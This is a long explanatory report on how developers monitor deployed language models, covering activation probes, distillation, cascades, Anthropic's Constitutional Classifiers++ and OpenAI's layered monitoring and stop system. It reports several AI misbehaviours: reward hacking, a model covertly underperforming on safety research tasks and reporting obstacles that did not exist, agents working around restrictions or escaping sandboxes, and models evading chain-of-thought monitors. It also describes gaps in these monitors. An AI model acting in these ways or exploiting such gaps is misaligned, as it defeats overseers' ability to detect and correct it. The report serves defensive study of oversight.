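# Monitoring deployed AI models: what interpretability and distillation can assure

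## What is monitored after release, and what would count as assurance?

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system after its release, while people use it. These systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT. They respond to text with text, and increasingly they act as agents that run code, search the web or send messages for a user. Developers test these models before release and monitor them afterwards, mostly with software because the conversations run into the millions. A monitor is any automated system that scores a deployed model's inputs, outputs or internals to flag behaviour for action or review.

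The word "monitoring" also has wider uses. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US government publication, includes checks on service reliability and legal compliance. In *Position*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop want governments to connect data on how people use models with data on incidents and wider effects. A developer has the narrower question of whether anyone will notice if its model misbehaves or somebody misuses it.

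Interpretability and distillation both offer tools for monitoring deployed models. Interpretability studies the inner workings of neural networks. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) name monitoring among its goals and expect progress in the field to bring greater assurance about how AI systems behave. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer can use it to make a cheaper copy of a monitor that is too expensive to run on everything. With either tool, the developer gathers evidence under one set of conditions and relies on it under others, and it is often unclear how well the evidence applies there.

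### Why tests before release leave the question open

Developers choose the situations in which they test a model before release. They cannot test it in every environment it might encounter, so they rely on proxies, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, lists three weaknesses of the usual proxies. The test suite may be too narrow to cover every use that could go wrong. Its prompts are an unrepresentative sample of possible inputs, because testers choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble. Models also sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently.

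Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to predict how a model would misbehave after release, and their results give some idea of how much uncertainty remains. They took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then counted them again in real traffic after the release. Where the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation had predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions from an older set of test prompts, which OpenAI had chosen because earlier models had failed on them, were right in 7 of 13, about what guessing would achieve.

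The size of the change was harder to predict. The researchers froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes. They predicted that "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first appeared with GPT-5.1, would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 turns. The actual rate was 35.2. Across all 20 categories, the simulation did no better on the preregistered measure than assuming no change from the previous model. The researchers attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools whose state they could not reproduce.

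Tests can also miss problems that arise during longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way around it. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour. The company found it during limited internal use, paused access, and built new tests from what it had seen.

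In at least one OpenAI study, models that reasoned a great deal about what an evaluator wanted heeded warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. This is the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they recognised a test. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the test had some value for ranking models, but it was a poor guide to how often they heeded warnings in production.

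### What a monitor can read, and what it can do

The most accessible material is the text that passes between user and model, which consists of the inputs, including any documents the user supplies, and the outputs. When the model acts as an agent, there are also tool calls, which are commands it issues to other software, and their results. Many models also write a chain of thought, a reasoning text that comes before or between their actions. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that a second language model could catch cheating on coding tasks by reading this text, because the first model often stated its intention outright. When the researchers penalised such statements in training, the statements disappeared but most of the misbehaviour continued.

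A model's activations are the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes text. People cannot read them directly, but a developer can train a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to predict a label such as "harmful request". The probe produces a single score per exchange or per token, and running it takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations.

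Large developers use several of these materials at once. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that starts with activation probes, followed by model-based review and then human response. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking*, the reviewing model reads recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.

Monitors also differ in how much they cover at once. A monitor that scores single actions can pass every step of a session whose overall result nobody would have approved, so OpenAI added one that reads long-running sessions as a whole. Other monitors review conversations long after they end. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used language models to search past conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened. Such conversations were roughly twice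 as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's written rules for its models' behaviour.

When a score is high enough, the monitor can log the exchange, alert somebody, block the reply, pause the session, or escalate the case to a human reviewer or a monitor that takes more compute to run. Logging doesn't disturb users, but it doesn't prevent harm either. Blocking can prevent harm, but false alarms block innocent users, and OpenAI points out that a developer who blocks an action learns less about what the model would have done next. OpenAI's monitor for long sessions instead pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

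### One thousand exchanges

Suppose that a developer has 1,000 exchanges between users and a model. Human reviewers have labelled 20 of them harmful and 980 harmless. A probe gives each exchange a score between 0 and 1. The score does nothing until the developer picks a threshold, the value above which the monitor flags an exchange. Invented results for two thresholds might look like this:

| Threshold | Harmful flagged (of 20) | Harmless flagged (of 980) | Recall | False positive rate | Share of flags that are correct |
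|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 49 | 95% | 5% | 28% |
| 0.8 | 14 | 10 | 70% | 1% | 58% |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false negative rate is the share it misses, which is 5% at the lower threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The last column gives precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful. At the lower threshold, a reviewer receives 68 flags, 19 of them for harmful cases.

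The better threshold depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag only sends the exchange to a second monitor, 49 false alarms are tolerable. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI designed its first-stage probes this way, to catch as much as possible while accepting false alarms. The developer may well prefer the higher threshold, and accept six misses, if a flag blocks the reply.

Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on the threshold, and they usually choose AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. With 20 harmful and 980 harmless exchanges, there are 20 × 980 = 19,600 possible pairs. If the harmful exchange scores higher in 19,208 of them, the AUROC is 0.98.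 Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC is useful for comparing probes, but it averages over thresholds that no one would use, so two probes with the same AUROC can differ considerably in recall at a false positive rate of 1%.

Suppose a large language model, acting as the teacher, flags 30 of the same thousand exchanges, of which 18 are harmful and 12 are harmless. The developer then distills the teacher by training a small student on its verdicts. Fidelity is how often the student gives the same answer as the teacher, whether or not that answer is right. A perfect copy has a fidelity of 100% and repeats the teacher's two misses and twelve false alarms. A student that never flags anything still agrees with the teacher on 970 exchanges, so its fidelity is 97% even though its recall is zero.

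### What can change after the measurement

These figures all describe one model, one set of exchanges and one list of harms, and each of the three can change independently.

With new traffic, the model and the harms stay the same but the exchanges change, perhaps because users in another country have arrived or short chats have given way to long coding sessions. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the data on which a developer trained or tested a system and the data it receives in use. If harmful requests only become rarer, falling from twenty in the thousand exchanges to two, recall and the false positive rate stay the same, but there are now about 50 false alarms for at most two real cases caught. If harmful requests arrive in wording that the probe's training data lacked, recall may fall too. Williams and colleagues offer mildly reassuring evidence about the behaviour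 of the model itself. If their simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the change in conversations between two releases would have thrown their forecasts off by a factor of about 2.5 at most. But they studied a single product and left out business customers, coding tools and file attachments, where the change might well be larger.

Some failures are of a kind the developer did not anticipate when writing the labels. Sheahan calls these "unknown unknowns" and argues that they inevitably surface only in real use. In one case that came to light in late 2026, OpenAI's flagship model did worse work when a task looked like safety research, according to an OpenAI report quoted by the commentator thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The model added needless prerequisites, dropped working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. On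 otherwise matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the hidden grading items under a safety framing and about 16% under a capabilities framing. Researchers noticed the behaviour, but in most of the sessions the company's monitors had not flagged it as misalignment. One OpenAI researcher says there is no evidence that the behaviour is strategic, and that the model may just treat such tasks as dubious without openly refusing them. A monitor trained to recognise harmful requests would have had little evidence of the problem, because the requests were harmless.

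The third change is a new model, whether a full replacement or an update of the old one. This most obviously affects probes, because a probe reads the activations of one particular network, and after retraining the same position in a vector may not carry the same information. Monitors that read text will still run on a new model, but the text may have become less informative. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. OpenAI accepts that evidence which justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next.

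In practice, these changes tend to occur together. Calculator hacking and the persistence of OpenAI's long-running agent were both new failures that came with new models. An experiment that makes all the changes at once can show that recall fell, but not why. Without knowing why, a developer cannot tell whether to collect more data, write new labels or retrain the probe.

### From a test score to an assurance

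Assurance is justified confidence, based on stated evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds under stated conditions. Readers need to know the conditions to check the claim, and they need the claim to interpret the evidence.

"This probe found 95% of the harmful prompts in this test set" reports a past result, and anyone with the test set can repeat the count. "Harmful use of this model will be noticed" is a prediction that doesn't specify a threshold, a type of traffic or a version of the model. To support the second claim with the first, a developer would have to add at least the following.

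- Labels that match the claim. A set of harmful prompts covers requests that look harmful on their own. Harmful use also includes a run of innocent-looking requests that add up to something else.
- Enough cases. If the 95% stands for 19 prompts out of 20, an exact 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 75% to 99.9%. With 950 out of 1,000 it shrinks to roughly 93% to 96%. Even then it holds only for prompts from the same source.
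- The false positive rate at the threshold in use. A monitor that flags everything finds 100% of the harmful prompts.
- Recall on live traffic, including traffic from people who are trying to get past the monitor. The prompts in a fixed test set do not adapt. A determined user can rephrase until something works.
- Some evidence about failures outside the labels. This is hard to come by. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, the company is still assessing whether its probes detect unknown forms of misalignment, and in the meantime it sends a random 5% of the traffic that the probes let through to the next monitor.
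- Proof that the monitor is switched on wherever the claim applies. Diario TI also reports that a serious incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment, began in internal evaluations where the company was not running its misalignment monitors. No test score helps there.
- A person or a process that acts on the flag, and a time limit. In a case that September, OpenAI's monitors detected a model reaching the internet from a supposedly isolated environment within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. A flag that someone opens a month afterwards is also "noticed", in a sense that helps nobody.
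- A rule for when the evidence expires, with a fresh test after each change of model.

Probably no developer could supply all of this for a sentence as broad as the second one, but a developer could support a narrower claim, such as "In March, on English-language chat with version 3 of this model, the probe at threshold 0.5 flagged at least 85% of requests for help with fraud, and a reviewer opened every flag within an hour." The developer would need a log of when each flag was opened, and reviewers would have to label a random sample of that month's chats, including chats that the probe had passed. Once version 4 replaces version 3, the claim is still true of March, but the developer has to test the probe again before making the same claim about April.

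## How does a probe read a model's activations in live traffic?

Alain and Bengio introduced probes in 2016 to find out what information a network's layers contain. Safety researchers later turned them into monitors, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's Gemini models. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the activations, which the developer compares with a threshold. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty is in getting good labels and combining thousands of token scores into one decision.

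### Training the probe

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, wanted a probe to flag exchanges in which a model's output could cause serious real-world harm. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the training examples. Particular words in the first examples gave away the label, so the researchers had GPT-4o generate situations and then write requests for each one in different tones, lengths and languages. GPT-4o also rated how much was at stake in each example, and the researchers discarded those it marked as ambiguous. It labelled the test data in the same way, so the probe's test scores partly measure how well it agrees with GPT-4o, although human labels on a subset mostly matched GPT-4o's.

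The next step is to run every example through the model that the probe will monitor. In this case it was Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available 80-layer model from Meta. The researchers recorded its activations at layer 31, which had worked best in early trials. Each token gives a vector of 8,192 numbers, so an exchange of 1,000 tokens gives about eight million. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that at Anthropic, moving saved activations in and out of storage took far longer than recomputing them during training.

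The developer then fits a logistic regression. Let hₜ be the activation vector at token t. The linear probe is

pₜ = σ(w · hₜ + b)

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in hₜ, and b is a constant. The sum inside the brackets is the logit. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1. With only three activations (1.0, 0.4, 0.6), weights (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1, the logit is 2 − 0.4 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.9, and the score is about 0.71.

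Training adjusts w and b but not the model. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for an example labelled harmful and −log(1 − p) for one labelled harmless, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. The labels usually apply to whole exchanges rather than to tokens, so one simple method is to average the vectors of each exchange and fit the regression to the averages. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did this with about 70,000 synthetic prompts, then applied the resulting w and b to one token at a time.

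### From token scores to an action

The probe scores each token as the model processes it, and pooling combines these scores into one. A plain average can miss a short harmful passage in a long harmless document, while with a maximum, a single odd token can determine the result. McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling methods. Using only the last token's score consistently worked badly. Averages worked best, especially one in which the probe learns how much weight to give each token.

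The developer then sets a threshold and decides what happens when a score exceeds it. The probe had an average AUROC above 0.91 on test sets that differed substantially from its training data. At a false positive rate of 1%, it found only 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. Live traffic is probably harder, because they removed ambiguous cases from the test sets too.

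Live servers also differ from the machine on which the developer trained the probe. They process requests in batches of varying size, which affects how the hardware rounds its sums. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes under one configuration and checked whether their verdicts changed under others. Only 0.076% of verdicts changed at the end of the prompt, but 12.9% changed where the two runs had generated different tokens. A rounding difference can change which word the model chooses, and the probe then scores a different reply. With a common 16-bit number format, a quarter of the runs had diverged by the twentieth token when only the batch size changed. The probes themselves were robust, at least on the film reviews and spam messages that Khatri used, but a developer who replays a flagged exchange may not get the same text or the same verdict.

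### Why probes are cheap

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products. For activations of width 8,192, this takes about 16,000 operations per token (2 × 8,192). A separate language model used as a monitor needs roughly two operations per parameter per token, or about 16 billion for a model with 8 billion parameters. The probe therefore uses about a million times fewer operations, in line with the saving that McKenzie and colleagues report.

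Reading more layers takes more compute, but hardly enough to matter. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on 46 layers of width 4,096 needs 377,000 operations per token. A small external monitor with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

These figures leave out the compute needed to produce the activations, which the monitored model produces anyway. That is fair for a developer who runs its own model, but an outside auditor who wanted to use the probe on saved transcripts would have to run the large model again.

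### Cascades

A probe that uses little compute but isn't accurate enough to block replies can still select which exchanges a more compute-intensive monitor should check. This arrangement is called a cascade. If the probe uses C₁ compute per exchange, the second monitor uses C₂, and the probe passes on a fraction f of the traffic, the average compute per exchange is C₁ + f × C₂. C₁ is close to zero for a probe, so the average for a given monitor depends almost entirely on f.

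McKenzie and colleagues took the exchanges whose probe scores were closest to the median, sent them to a language model, and averaged its scores with the probe's. This often performed as well as using a language model alone, with a half or a third of the compute. Choosing exchanges near the median suited their test sets, where half of the exchanges were high-stakes. In ordinary traffic, high-stakes exchanges are rare and the median exchange is almost certainly harmless, so it makes more sense to send the exchanges with the highest scores, as Anthropic's systems do.

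A cascade misses any harmful exchange that the probe fails to pass on to the second monitor. If the probe passes on 90% of harmful exchanges and the second monitor catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues sometimes found that a cascade did slightly better than its strongest member alone, because the two monitors made different mistakes and the first one screened out some false alarms. They warn that this advantage may not last against attackers, who need only get past the weaker monitor. Their probes had faced only attacks aimed at other systems.

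### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic published a fuller test, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in January 2026. Its Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their training data is synthetic and generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. The first generation judged prompts and responses separately. The paper describes three successors, each of which needs less compute or is harder to get past than the first generation. The last of the three uses a probe.

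The researchers first replaced the classifier that received only the prompt with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the response together with its prompt as the model writes it, because some responses look innocent without the prompt. This made the system harder to get past but increased the compute it used by half. They then added a smaller language model to screen all traffic first, which reduced compute to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier used.

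In the final system, a linear probe screens the traffic. In the main experiments, the probe read all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 at once, and using fewer layers gave worse results. The team trained the probe on a larger classifier's scores, so it is distilled from that classifier. Ordinary yes-or-no labels worked about equally well.

One of two changes to the standard training was to average the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that one strange token could not raise an alarm. If fifteen tokens have a logit of −3 and one has +5, the +5 token alone would score 0.99, but the window averages −2.5 and scores 0.08. In live use, the system keeps a running average instead, so it has to store only one number.

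They also changed the loss, because the probe has to judge a reply before it is complete. Two replies may share a harmless opening, after which only one turns harmful. Standard training pushes the probe towards 0.5 throughout the shared opening, since half of the examples with that opening carry the harmful label. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each position t by

exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

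where zₜ is the smoothed logit, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ controls how sharply the weights concentrate. With τ = 1, as in the paper, and just two positions with logits of −4 and 2, the second gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can therefore call the opening harmless at almost no penalty. A confident alarm anywhere in a harmless reply remains expensive, as it should, because one alarm can stop the whole reply.

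On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, the probe did better than the smaller of two external classifiers and almost as well as the larger, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the probe's logit with the larger classifier's worked much better than using either alone. The scores of these two were also less correlated than those of the two external classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test data itself, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should, although equal weights came close to the best. *Activation Monitoring*, an earlier conference paper, had found that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated.

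The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final logit is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic ran the system for a month in shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic without acting on it. The probe would have passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system would have refused about 0.05%.

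| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious breaches found | Breaches per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

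The paper's headline saving of about 40 times is in compute relative to the exchange classifier. Relative to the cascade of two language models, the saving is about eight times. If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, running the smaller one takes about a third of a unit. In the cascade, the smaller classifier screens everything and passes about 10% to the larger one, for a total of roughly 0.43 units. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, for a total of about 0.055 units. Anthropic's own summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to compute if it guarded Claude Opus 4.

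The refusal figures are less impressive than the savings. Anthropic's summary reports an 87% drop, from the 0.38% the company had published for its original system to 0.05%. Its newer version of the first-generation system refused 0.073%, so the drop from there is about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The flag rate also does not measure recall.

### How much the attack tests show

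Anthropic paid outsiders to try to break each system (red-teaming). A breach counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. In about 1,700 hours of testing the final system, the outsiders found one serious breach and no method that worked on all eight questions.

A rate estimated from one breach is very uncertain. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 0.028 per thousand attempts, which includes the first generation's 0.019. The interval also treats attempts as independent, but they surely weren't, because testers learn as they go. Between rounds, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave later testers sample questions with marking criteria. The samples and criteria should have made the later systems easier to break, which probably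 counts in those systems' favour. The evidence suggests that the final system is at least as robust as the first generation and uses far less compute, but it is too weak to establish that the system is nearly four times as robust.

Cunningham and colleagues report several caveats. Experts outside the paid programme found methods that worked across the questions against the cascade of two language models, though this took considerable effort and automated tools. In the tests on saved attacks, the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the classifier raised an alarm at any point in the reply, even after harmful text had appeared, so they may have underestimated the attackers' success. They found that ordinary software faults could let attackers bypass the classifiers, however good those were. They recommend repeated human red-teaming because developers can overfit to a fixed set of tests.

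### Do the model's own activations help?

Probes are worth using simply because they take little compute. Activations may also contain evidence about the model's behaviour that the text lacks. The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ made different mistakes from the external classifiers, which is consistent with this, but it also had a different architecture and an underlying model of a different size, and either could explain the different mistakes.

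*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) reports that probes on five models judged whether code was secure with 72% to 77% accuracy. When asked for a yes or no, the same models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. However, the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on similar examples and the prompted models were not. A text classifier trained on those examples might have done as well as the probes.

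In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment. They gave models a moral dilemma from an online forum and a hint about which answer the user favoured. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The researchers also ran the model without the hint, so they could check the monitor's prediction. They switched off the chain of thought so that the monitor could not read the model's reasoning.

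One monitor read activations from the original run. Three others read activations from the same model as it processed an altered transcript, but still had to predict what had happened in the original run. One alteration paraphrased the transcript, another put the same words into a single message, and the third added an instruction at the top of the conversation. If the original activations held important evidence that was missing from the altered runs, these three monitors should have done clearly worse.

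The monitors that saw the original wording did only slightly worse. Across four models, the monitor with the original activations reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 and led the strongest alternative by 0.004 to 0.014. For one model, the confidence interval for that lead included zero. Paraphrasing had a larger effect and lowered the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10. In a second task, models reviewed proposed code changes that came with a planted note urging acceptance. The monitor with the original activations again did best of the four, leading the strongest alternative by about 0.01 and the other two by 0.02 to 0.06. But for one of the two models, a simple measure of how strongly the model had preferred its answer scored higher than any trained monitor, though not conclusively.

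The advantage was larger on examples where paraphrasing changed what the model would have answered without the hint. Text may be the poorest guide to behaviour in these cases, so developers may need the most help with them.

This evidence doesn't transfer directly to linear probes. Oldfield and colleagues used LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that switch on after the exchange has ended and can draw on everything the model has stored about it. All their monitors also used the same model, so the experiment shows that the original run adds little to what that model gets from replaying the text. It doesn't show whether a different model reading the text would do as well. They also cite recent studies in which monitors with access to activations had no consistent advantage over text-only ones. For now, the argument that probes need less compute is better supported.

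### Predicting a label and finding a cause

A probe's high accuracy shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the label, but not that the model uses that information to produce its output. Activations contain a great deal of information about the text the model has processed, and much of it may have no effect on what the model does next.

Researchers have two main ways to check a probe. They can train the same kind of probe on random labels for words. If it succeeds there too, its accuracy on the real labels may come from memorising words. They can also remove the direction the probe relies on from the activations and see whether the model behaves differently. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a study in which Elazar and colleagues did this.

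Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran the removal test on a probe for true and false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of features from a learned dictionary, to rank features by their weight in the probe and by their influence on the model's answer. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing features from this overlap changed the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed the answer on 6%, and removing random features changed it on 1%. When the researchers chose features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. They tested one probe on one fairly small model, so the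 exact figures may not apply to others.

A similar gap appears in networks that process images. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), probes accurately recovered the number of objects in a picture from certain final-layer activations that had no causal influence on the network's answer. Activations in the middle layers did influence the answer, but probes recovered the number from them poorly.

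In Anthropic's experiments, a weighted sum of activations helped to separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones. Anthropic's summary goes further than this evidence when it likens the probe's signal to "Claude's gut intuitions" about a request, because the experiments do not show that the model has formed a judgement about harm or that any such judgement affects its reply.

A monitor can work well using information that the model itself doesn't use, as long as that information keeps occurring alongside the harm. When it no longer does, the monitor can make mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues gave their probe a message from someone who had used the emergency exit to collect a food delivery and wondered whether this was wrong. The probe classified the message as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they deleted the word "emergency".

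## How do developers combine monitors into a working system?

When a probe raises an alarm, someone has to check whether it is right and decide what to do. Large developers get too many alarms for people to investigate them all, so they put further monitors between the probe and the human reviewer. OpenAI described such a system on 29 October 2026. It mainly covers the company's own use of its models in training runs, evaluations, and employees' work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while customers get a narrower version.

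### From the probes to a human responder

OpenAI divides the automated part into four layers, numbered 0 to 3. The early layers use little compute and the later ones use more.

The activation probes (layer 0) send everything they flag to the next layer, plus the random 5% of the rest. Without that sample, no later layer would see unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour that the probes scored low. An exchange that the probes miss has only a 5% chance of being sampled, so OpenAI can use the sample to learn what the probes tend to miss, but can't count on it to stop a particular incident.

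Two kinds of traffic skip the probes and go straight to the next layer: internal Codex traffic and frontier reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which OpenAI's most capable models attempt tasks and receive rewards for success. NDTV Profit gives "the sensitivity of the probes" as the reason, which could mean that the probes miss too much on this traffic or flag too much of it.

Layer 1 is a language model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use. According to Diario TI (2026), this model has the same context the agent had when it acted. It checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. For traffic that skips the probes, it runs at the end of each turn and at each compaction, when the agent replaces its long history with a summary to free up space in its context window. OpenAI is moving towards a check at least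 every 30 minutes.

The reviewer often can't tell from recent text whether an action was legitimate. For example, an agent that attacks a server may be misbehaving or carrying out an assigned security exercise. An investigative agent (layer 2) therefore takes over the flagged cases. It can read the monitored agent's available transcripts from before and after each compaction, look up the purpose of an evaluation, and run code in a sandbox (an isolated environment) to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses two kinds of investigator. The security investigator looks for incidents that someone may need to stop, such as an agent escaping its sandbox. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour that deserves study even if it poses no immediate danger.

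For internal Codex traffic, evaluations and reinforcement learning runs, layer 3 compares the transcript with outside evidence, including network logs and records of earlier incidents. This helps when an agent's account is incomplete or false. For example, if an agent reports that it installed a package, a network log may show that it also contacted an outside server. But layer 3 makes this comparison only after the reviewer has flagged something. If the reviewer sees nothing suspicious in the transcript, this system never checks the logs, although ordinary security software may still monitor the network.

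The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. When paging is on, a high-priority alert typically reaches OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts also pause the workload automatically. OpenAI doesn't page people around the clock for everything because of false alarms. It is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

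OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop a model once a person or a monitor decides to intervene. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language news report, describes a central service called Control Room. Every research job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before it produces a reply. If someone has stopped the job, Control Room denies permission. The model can take up to 35 seconds to stop because the software stores permissions for a short time. If Control Room fails, frontier research models can't produce anything until it recovers, so an attacker or agent couldn't keep a job running by crashing the service. With a stop this fast, most of the remaining delay is in noticing the problem and deciding to act.

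### How much compute monitoring takes

A language-model monitor as capable as the model it watches can roughly double the compute needed to run that model, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of research papers. Probes add almost no compute, which explains why OpenAI would want to run them before its reviewer wherever they work well enough.

Suppose, for illustration, that the probes flag 5% of the traffic. The random sample adds 5% of the other 95%, so the reviewer reads 9.75% of the traffic. If reviewing everything would double the compute, this arrangement adds about 10%. Even probes that never raised a false alarm could not bring the added compute much below 5%, because the reviewer would still read the random sample. OpenAI has to run the reviewer on all traffic that skips the probes.

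The true figures could be higher or lower. A reviewer that writes a short verdict needs less compute than an agent that writes a long solution, but a reviewer that rereads the same history at every check may need more. The investigators use much more compute per case but examine far fewer cases.

### Internal traffic and customers' traffic

The system's coverage and what happens after an alert both depend on the type of traffic. The table combines accounts from Diario TI and NDTV Profit with OpenAI's help pages.

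| Traffic | What OpenAI monitors | After a serious alert |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier reinforcement learning | Every run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI can page a responder at any hour |
| Evaluations | Every evaluation of the same models | OpenAI pages responders in working hours only |
| Internal Codex | All traffic | Paging is off |
| Customers' use of Astra with tools | ChatGPT, Codex and part of the API | The system can pause or end the conversation, and OpenAI's staff do not routinely review it |

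OpenAI also monitors most workloads of models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that, by 18 November, monitoring covered all internal deployments that use tools. According to the same post, OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment during training, so it relies more on sandboxes and monitors then, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access.

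For customers, monitoring depends on the model's capabilities. GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI monitors customers' use of models above this threshold when the models use tools.

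This external monitor checks whether an agent has understood its instructions when a mistake could do damage, such as when it accesses or transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. It looks for errors by the agent, while other safety checks deal with users who ask for something forbidden.

It is less clear which API requests the system covers. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, states that the system monitors all requests to Astra-class models through the Responses API, one of the interfaces that businesses use to build on OpenAI's models. It can stop a conversation automatically only if the request uses one of three mechanisms that let it recognise later requests as part of the same conversation. Otherwise it can only send an alert. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, a help page for users, states that the system monitors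 API requests when they use one of those mechanisms, which suggests that it leaves out the rest. Both pages state that it doesn't cover Chat Completions, another interface for the same purpose.

The monitor also works asynchronously, so the agent carries on while the monitor reviews what it has already done. If an agent deletes a customer's files and the monitor flags the deletion a minute later, the system can block the agent's next step but can't restore the files. An alert may record that the system has paused a request, but OpenAI warns that this confirms only that the system registered a block, so the customer still has to check whether the agent stopped.

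The investigation that follows is mostly the customer's job too. A ChatGPT user can often read the monitor's findings and let the work continue, but a stopped conversation in the API can't resume. Customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't keep their content, may not get a detailed explanation of what went wrong. The agreement can also limit how much context the monitor has.

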